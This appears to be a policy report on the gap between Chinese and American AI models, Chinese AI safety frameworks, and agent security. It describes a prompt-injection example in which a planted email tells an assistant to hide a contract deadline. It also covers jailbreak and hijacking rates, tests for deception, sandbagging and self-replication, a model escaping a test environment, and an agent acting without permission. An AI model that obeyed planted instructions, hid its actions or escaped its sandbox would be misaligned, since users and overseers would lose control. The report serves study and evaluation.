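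Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro from K3 mainly through more reinforcement learning on the same base model, which avoided the expense of pre-training a new one. It also made a change that lowers the cost of processing long documents.

All three American models in the table now have newer rivals. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, Anthropic reports 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), while Moonshot reports 70.0 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On OSWorld 2.1, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Claude scored 89.3 and Kimi 79.6. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little, but the gap of nearly ten points on OSWorld is probably a real lead.

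Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model, scores 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have models that score between the two. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting and otherwise ties with GPT-6.2 Astra and others at 62.

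In April, the best Chinese models were only 6 points behind GPT-5.5, at 54 against 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The gap has since tripled, but Artificial Analysis has also changed its tests. Some of the new ones, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up, are hard for Chinese models. The American companies also released much stronger models in the autumn, so it is difficult to tell how much of the wider gap comes from the new tests and how much from the new models.

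Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The gap is less clear for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which was released on 16 November without its weights. Tom's Hardware described Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model, which suggests that Qwen4-Max scored lower or had no score yet. MiniMax's M4 doesn't appear in any of these comparisons.

### Models from institutes and state-owned companies

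Most models from the institutes and state-owned companies are missing from the international rankings. Epoch AI lists several InternLM models that the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2023 but gives them no overall score. The CAISI evaluations all cover models from private companies.

The laboratory tested its Intern-S1-Pro alongside Kimi K2.5, which allows a rough estimate of how far it trails American models. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5 at 148.2, below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out 173 days earlier. Intern-S1-Pro trailed Kimi K2.5 in general knowledge, mathematics and programming, so despite its high science scores, it was probably at least six months behind in general ability when it came out.

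The institutes' newer models are built on companies' model weights, so CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro offer a first guess at how far Atria Dawn Preview and Nex-N2.5 Max trail American models. Further training may have changed the institutes' models a good deal, however.

China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview has scores on SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of benchmarks, but converting them into a lag in months would require scores for a series of American models on the same tasks. There seem to be no usable scores for China Mobile's Jiutian or iFlytek's Spark-X2.6.

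### Tests that developers can practise for

Developers can raise a model's score on a public test without making the model better at anything else. The test questions may end up in the training data, or the developer may train the model on many similar tasks. Training on similar tasks is legitimate, and American companies do it too, but both make a model look better at unfamiliar work than it is.

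*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six on the public ones. Epoch AI cites the same pattern as a reason its four-month figure may be too low. CAISI's results also show a larger gap on a private test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench.

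Practice may not account for all of that difference. Private tests are often newer and harder, and harder tests can reveal differences between strong models that easier ones miss. A fair check would compare scores on old and new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

The benchmarks a developer omits also matter. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent work and, according to scaling01, none covered long documents, hacking or serious mathematics. Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and found that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

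### Distillation as an explanation

American officials and companies say that Chinese developers keep up partly by training on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. The most specific evidence is Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Moonshot and DeepSeek. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive, targeted extraction of American models' capabilities, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports, and Moonshot credits its own design changes.

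Millions of exchanges are good evidence that copying took place, if Anthropic identified the users correctly, but they don't show how much it improved the models. To look for an effect, scaling01 compared rates of progress. Chinese developers' scores on Artificial Analysis's main index had risen faster than American developers' since about the autumn of 2025. This is weak evidence, as scaling01 admits. Catching up may be easier than leading, and the Chinese developers may have trained hard for the kinds of tasks in that index.

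The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. A student model learns only from the answers it gets, and American models refuse many requests to attack software, so Kimi K3 may have had few hacking examples to learn from. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put little effort into hacking because its own benchmarks didn't test it.

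Kimi K3's large size also helps explain how well it performs. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi argues that the model is about as good as one would expect at that size, and that distillation from Claude clearly contributed but explains nowhere near all of its performance. The article puts K3 about six months behind American models. Distillation alone also can't explain results like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's on DeepSWE, where it beat every American model in Moonshot's table.

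Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months as a result. If it does, it will be hard to tell why, because the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect only weeks after Anthropic's change.

### Price per token and price per task

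Chinese models are usually much cheaper per token. TecAdmin lists output prices per million tokens of $40 for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, $15 for Gemini 4 Neon and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max. But a model with a lower price per token can cost more per task if it uses many more tokens. For example, three million tokens at $4 per million cost $12, while one million tokens at $10 per million cost $10. Kimi K3's published scores all came from its highest setting, which uses a lot of tokens.

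CAISI avoids this problem by comparing the full cost of tasks that both models solved. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The advantage is modest, but it is an improvement on 2025, when CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in both cost and performance.

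The savings are bigger in comparison with the large American models. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7 and trailed Opus 4.8 by about four points in one set of command-line tests that Mozilla charted. It also reports that each test cost less than a fifth as much with GLM-5.2. A customer with a fixed budget may therefore get more work out of a Chinese model even if it is months behind.

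American companies have responded with lower prices. The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reports that OpenAI decided to cut the price of one of its GPT-5.6 models by 80 percent and that Anthropic dropped a planned increase. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, eight of the ten most used models in the month to August were Chinese. But Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task. Customers apparently still pay more for American models for difficult or important work.

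Running a downloaded model on one's own machines is the cheapest option, but it often means using a weaker model. Even in compressed form, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. PLA units that want a model on an isolated network face the same choice: they can buy a lot of hardware or accept a model that is further behind.

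### Models that American companies hold back

Release dates also don't show how long a model existed before its release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so only the difference between American and Chinese release delays affects the gap. That difference is unknown, but scaling01 argues that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the gap.

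Some American models never reach the general public. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organizations it has vetted. Epoch AI and Raschka warn that their figures leave out unreleased models. The omission matters most in fields such as hacking, where companies have the strongest reasons to hold a model back.

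### Whether the gap matters

The think tank CNAS argues that what a model can do matters more than its rank. This is convincing for tasks with a fixed difficulty, because a model that can find a way into a power company's computers is dangerous whatever its rank.

Relative position matters more in a contest. If American defenders get a model for finding software flaws four months before attackers get one as good, they have four months to fix the flaws it finds. In a war, the side with better planning software could gain an advantage even if both sides' software was good by past standards. The number of chips also matters, because it limits how many copies of a model each side can run.

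A lag of a given number of months also represents more progress than it used to. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks half as long, and one eight months behind can complete tasks a quarter as long.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American companies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian concludes that American policy implicitly treats a larger lead as always better. If so, it makes little difference to that policy whether the true gap is three months or eight.

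## Safety research and risk rules in state institutions

A model that trails the best American one by half a year can still help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds the Intern models, has published a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It wrote the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They released it in July 2025 as an example for other developers, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

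### Yellow lines and red lines

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks by their source. Outsiders may misuse a model, a model may undermine human control, operators of critical infrastructure may make mistakes, and institutions may fail to keep up with the technology. According to the project's website, loss of control includes a gradual decline in human oversight, even if no model resists human control.

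A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is getting close. The laboratory had proposed yellow lines in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), partly to complement the policies under which Anthropic tightens its safeguards as its models become more capable. The two lines create three zones:

- Green: the developer can release the model normally but keeps monitoring it.
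- Yellow: the developer strengthens the safeguards and restricts how it deploys the model.
- Red: the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

### From a threat to a decision

The laboratory's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), gives enough detail to follow one biological risk from start to finish.

1. The starting point is a red line: a model should not make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents.
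2. The team describes how that could happen, including who would do it, in what setting and with what help from the model. In one scenario, someone with low or moderate skill is building a weapon and needs expert help when a laboratory procedure fails.
3. The team picks tests of that ability. One asks a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, which human experts manage 38.4 percent of the time. Another asks questions about protocols, and experts get 79 percent right.
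4. The yellow line is the experts' average error rate, (61.6 + 21.0) / 2 = 41.3 percent. A model that makes fewer errors than this has crossed it.
5. The developer of such a model strengthens its safeguards and restricts access.

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1 percent on the first test, beating the experts, and DeepSeek-R1 came within about two points of them on the second. On average, the leading models' error rates were close to the yellow line. The testers made little effort to draw out the models' full ability and suspected that a determined user could push them past the line. They could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

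A developer with that result can treat its model as yellow to be safe or keep classifying it as green. Anthropic had recently taken the first approach with Claude Opus 4, partly as a precaution.

The yellow line for hazardous biological knowledge has a flaw that matters a great deal for Chinese developers. The published threshold matches a simple average of four numbers: the share of hazardous biology questions a model gets wrong, the share of protein-toxicity questions it gets wrong, and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. The line is at 55 percent, and higher is safer. DeepSeek-R1 answered 86.3 percent of the hazardous questions and 88.4 percent of the toxicity questions correctly. If it also refused every harmful request, it would score

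(13.7 + 11.6 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 56.3

and stay in the green zone, although it knows more than the experts. But R1 is an open-weight model, and people who download it can train the refusals away. With no refusals, its score would be 6.3. The threshold is therefore a reasonable guide for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers and a poor one for a model that anyone can modify.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers advanced models whose weights are public. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai, a leading private developer.

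### Tests of 18 models

The 2025 report covers eight Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten Western models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. It omits the laboratory's own InternLM models, so readers can't tell which zone those models would fall in.

| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | Breaking into servers; building a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
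| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, refusals | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most models yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during AI development | No model crossed the yellow line |
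| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. But newer models tended to score worse than older ones on hacking, persuasion and collusion.

Safeguards were weakest in chemistry, where most models refused fewer than a tenth of harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 79.4 percent of the questions on hazardous chemistry, compared with 43.3 percent for experts. These scores may overstate how much the models would help an attacker. In earlier trials that the report cites, people with a language model did no better than people who had only the internet. The laboratory ran no such trials and lists this as a limitation.

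The study tested persuasion on 8,913 human participants. Each participant discussed three topics, such as nuclear power or AI in the courts, with a model and rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. The model posed as a helpful assistant while pushing them towards the opposite view. Claude Sonnet 4 moved people in the intended direction in 63.1 percent of conversations, DeepSeek-R1 in 57.4 percent and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 41.1 percent.

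A one-point move counts as success here, even if the person still disagrees. Some people also change their answer for no particular reason, so it helps to subtract the conversations that moved people the wrong way, about 15 percent for Claude and 28 percent for Qwen. This leaves net rates of roughly 48 and 13 percent, a wider gap than the one between the original success rates. The report's average shifts of about 2 points probably leave out failed conversations, because the reported spread is too small for an average over all conversations.

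The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas and leaves out biology and chemistry, on which the first report was inconclusive. It adds harder hacking scenarios and studies agents whose behaviour gets worse as they expand their own memory and tools. It also goes beyond measuring models by proposing and testing ways to reduce the risks. The laboratory has also released software for other testers. DeepSafe runs safety tests from more than 25 datasets, and DeepScan helps diagnose failures.

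### Safety through an agent's values

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) proposes building safety into an agent's goals instead of relying on it to refuse unsafe requests. For example, an agent that values safety would move a cup away from the edge of a table without a specific rule requiring it.

Guiding an agent by values could work better than refusals in situations that no rule covers. But an agent that picks its own tasks can also do harm unprompted, so a wrong weight in its values is more dangerous than in a chatbot. A useful test would be to give BIGAI's agent, TongTong, a task it values highly, tell it to stop halfway and see whether it obeys.

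Local governments have also founded institutes specifically for AI safety. Shanghai and Beijing each opened one in the summer of 2024, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the Beijing institute. In 2026 the institute published a set of tests for severe risks, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Of the 21 people who wrote the paper, 18 also list a laboratory at the academy's Institute of Automation. The number of Chinese safety institutes is therefore a poor measure of how many people work in them.

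### The national framework

National guidance comes from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration. It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The table draws on *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, for the first two versions and on TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) for the third.

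| Version | What it contains on loss of control |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0 (2025) | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; a new principle of preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself; whether this will outrun human prediction and control is an open question that calls for vigilance |

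The committee now thinks AI has begun to improve itself, but it does not say people are losing control. Version 3.0 also includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents, but it calls innovation the first priority and tells developers to treat development and security as equally important.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework covers content as well as severe risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the party's unwavering focus on what people can read and see. The framework also gives technical advice for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

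The government enforces its content rules much more strictly than its guidance on severe risks. Officials test what a chatbot says about politics before it can enter the model registry, and can keep it off the market. The framework has no comparable force. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to issue new binding rules since its generative AI rules, and instead exerts influence through TC260's yearly updates. The article on AI that China added to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 commits the government to supporting research, improving ethics guidelines and monitoring risks, but sets no danger threshold for a developer's model.

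In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard's version of a Reuters story. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, expects to be the first in the world.

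### A network instead of an institute

In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety and uses "network", a more accurate description of the body than "association".

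The network's founding members include Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and government think tanks, according to AI Safety in China. Most were already doing related work. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, written before China named a counterpart to the Western institutes, surveys similar Chinese bodies and describes most of the network's members.

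Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI are single government bodies that test models, and both tested Kimi K3. Members of the Chinese network can also test models, but several, including BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory, build their own. If the network became China's official tester, it would need a way to stop members from testing their own models.

The network also has a diplomatic purpose. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), other countries' institutes had formed an international group without China, and the launch positioned China to take part in international discussions. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying explained the network's mission at an event in Paris just before a global AI summit there. The network includes leading experts but faces obstacles to turning its ambition into influence, according to AI Frontiers'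 *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

### Xi Jinping's speech and the new world organisation

In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended Shanghai's World AI Conference for the first time. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure AI is always under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country*. tportal's *Xi najavio Kinu kao predvodnika* calls these Xi's clearest comments on AI safety so far and reports that he also urged guarding against loss-of-control scenarios.

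The idea had already reached China's leaders through scientists. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Xi's words then spread quickly through the bureaucracy. *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (Khaliq, 2026) lists the four questions about living with AI that Xi posed in his speech. Two months after the speech, the preface to Framework 3.0 took up "four questions of the era".

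The day before the speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). Its stated purpose is consultation and "healthy and orderly" development. The practical measures China announced at the conference mostly aim to spread the technology. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports that they include 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and centres for applying AI with regional groups. These measures may earn China goodwill abroad, but they would do little to stop a dangerous model.

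### Talks with the United States

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. In the view of Fudan University (2026), the meeting brought AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. The two sides launched an AI dialogue, but tportal reports that by mid-July they were still preparing for their first government-level talks on AI under Trump. The leaders later reached an understanding that people should take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how to verify this.

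Some American experts doubt that China wants more than that. The analyst Hart said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. The second complaint only partly fits the 2024 talks, where China's delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Hart sensibly proposes judging the new talks by whether China sends technical experts.

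Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States and China will eventually have to cooperate against threats such as AI-designed biological weapons. But he sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Chinese officials point to American models as a danger. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

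### Political control and concern about catastrophe

Researchers disagree about the purpose of China's AI safety research and risk rules. CNAS sees Chinese AI governance mainly as a tool of party control. Enforcement supports that view, since China's strictest AI rules deal with political speech. So does the state security minister's article, which describes AI safety as a contest with the United States.

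The government's technical guidance for Chinese developers discusses self-replicating models, which suggests that its concerns extend beyond political speech. Officials also react to specific incidents. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape such environments and attack real systems.

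A specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave perhaps the fairest description of Beijing's position before Mythos, saying that AI safety had risen much higher on the agenda but the government had not decided what it thought. Xi's speech and Framework 3.0 have since made the concern more explicit, but they haven't settled how much China would slow AI development for the sake of safety.

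The two motives also overlap more than the debate implies. A government preoccupied with control has its own reasons to fear an AI system that escapes human control, because the party would lose control of it too. Officials may see protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival as parts of the same job. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that Framework 2.0 protects all three, according to China Daily.

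Delaying or banning AI systems because of severe risks would be stronger evidence that the government takes those risks seriously than its written policies are. Regulators already keep products off the market over political speech. The mandatory standard for agents will be an early test of whether they can also block an agent because it can escape a sandbox or copy itself.

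## How outside analysts rate the safety of Chinese developers

China has no binding national rule on when a model is too dangerous to release, so much depends on what each company chooses to do. The broadest comparison of those choices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index gives Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− and DeepSeek an F. The highest grade is Anthropic's C+.

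### How the panel arrives at a grade

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six fields. They also sent each company a survey. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the fields they knew best. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who leads Beijing's AI safety institute. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's score in a field is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six field scores, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

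| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score (rounded) | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D− | F | F |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | C− | C− | F | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D− | D− | D | F | F |
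| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C− | D+ | F | D− | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | D | D | D− | D− |

("Existential safety" means plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed people.)

The Chinese companies are all in the lower half, along with the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. Z.ai and Alibaba do best on current harms, a category that relies heavily on safety test scores and known incidents. They beat Meta there and are one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They do worst where the panel needs documents describing a company's own procedures.

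### The same practices side by side

The table compares the three leading Western companies with the three Chinese ones, using the Future of Life Institute's findings.

| Practice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety framework | All three | None |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Documented, with efforts to draw out a model's full ability | Little or nothing to assess |
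| Safety information with each model | Test results, in less detail from Google | Alibaba discloses some of its models' tendencies to misbehave |
| Outside testing before release | Yes, but some of the testers are paid by the developer | Little or nothing to assess |
| Handling of incidents | OpenAI regularly reports misuse that it has stopped | Z.ai has some response procedures; Alibaba dealt properly with an agent that acted without permission |
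| Protection of weights from theft | Not graded | Not graded |

The institute could not grade how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose their methods. For an open-weight developer, theft matters mainly before release, since anyone can download the weights for free afterwards.

Z.ai's entry for safety frameworks needs a qualification because three of its staff helped write the 2026 framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. That framework is general guidance and does not commit Z.ai to anything.

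The leading companies' safety records also have gaps. No company ran trials to measure how much the models graded by the panel help people cause real harm, and almost none gets a fully independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI acknowledged that outside testers finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time.

### What the twelvefold hijacking figure measured

CAISI ran the best-known test of how a model behaves under attack, which grades for a developer's procedures don't measure. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American frontier models.

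In agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an honest user's agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user misses the deadline and sees nothing wrong.

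In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The wider evaluation covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). CAISI chose R1-0528 for the twelvefold comparison because it was DeepSeek's most secure model, but its summary does not specify which of the four American models it used.

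A ratio of 12 doesn't show how often the models fail, since it could mean 60 percent against 5 or 1.2 percent against 0.1. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives one pair of actual rates, for the older R1, which tried to send out two-step login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models. A company could not sensibly give an agent with that failure rate access to its email.

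CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a forbidden request so that the model will answer it. R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The test set-up may have favoured the American models. According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so the tests did not include any filters on DeepSeek's own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 cannot be downloaded, so CAISI presumably used them through their developers' services. The results are therefore a good guide for a business or army unit that runs DeepSeek on its own servers, but a weaker one for people who use DeepSeek's app.

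### Whether newer models repeat the finding

CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro contain no hijacking results.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed the largest public comparison, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. An attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model. The most and least robust models were both American: Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.5 percent of attacks succeeding, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 8.5 percent. That 17-fold gap is wider than the one CAISI found between DeepSeek and the American models, so the country a model comes from is a poor guide to its security.

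Even the lowest attack success rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries against Gemini or 200 against Claude. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was uncommon.

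*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) proposes a new set of attacks that tamper with an agent's task. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 23.2 percent of the time against DeepSeek V3.1, 17.4 percent against Kimi K2.5 and 12.9 percent against GLM-5.

Newer Chinese models are vulnerable too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, tested Kimi K3 on 40 injection tasks. Kimi K3 fully refused only 15 percent of them, and in 60 percent its behaviour was harmful enough to count as real help to the attacker. GLM-5.2 did slightly better and DeepSeek V4 Flash about the same. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the comparison included none of the leading American models.

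The software around a model also affects its safety. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) examined the program that turns DeepSeek's models into agents and found that attackers fully succeeded in 5.6 percent of 14,560 runs. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, one defence that only changed the prompt cut attackers' success rate from 17.4 to 7.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 and from 12.9 to 7.5 percent for GLM-5.

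Recent Chinese models can clearly still be hijacked, but it is unclear whether they have closed the gap with American models, because these papers use different attacks and scoring from CAISI's. Answering that would require running the same new attacks on current models from both countries. The public competition could provide that comparison if it includes current Chinese models. The organisers have kept repeating the competition, with rounds as recent as August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

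### Why open weights change what a safeguard can do

A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect it with several layers of safeguards, but most of them do not apply to a copy run from downloaded weights.

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | After download |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Works | Still works, unless someone trains the model on such material |
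| Training the model to refuse | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Further training can remove it |
| Filters that check requests and answers | Work, and the developer can update them | Gone, unless the user installs some |
| Watching accounts and banning abusers | Works | Impossible |
| Withdrawing a model after a problem | Works | Impossible for existing copies |

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop attacks on software. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders.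 Moonshot cannot add filters to the copies of K3 that other people hold, as it could have done if it had kept the model on its own servers.

The two institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the results can't be used to compare how well Chinese and American safeguards work, though they do show that K3's safeguards were not enough.

Openness also has safety benefits. Moonshot argues that a strong open model lets more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Outsiders can also test an open model thoroughly without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. A hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient data to China.

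### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, used the only safeguard in the table that still partly works after someone downloads the model. During development, the company found hacking material in both the mid-training text and the practice problems for reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot removed this material from both and kept ordinary programming.

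To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0 percent and the other version scored 90.5 percent.

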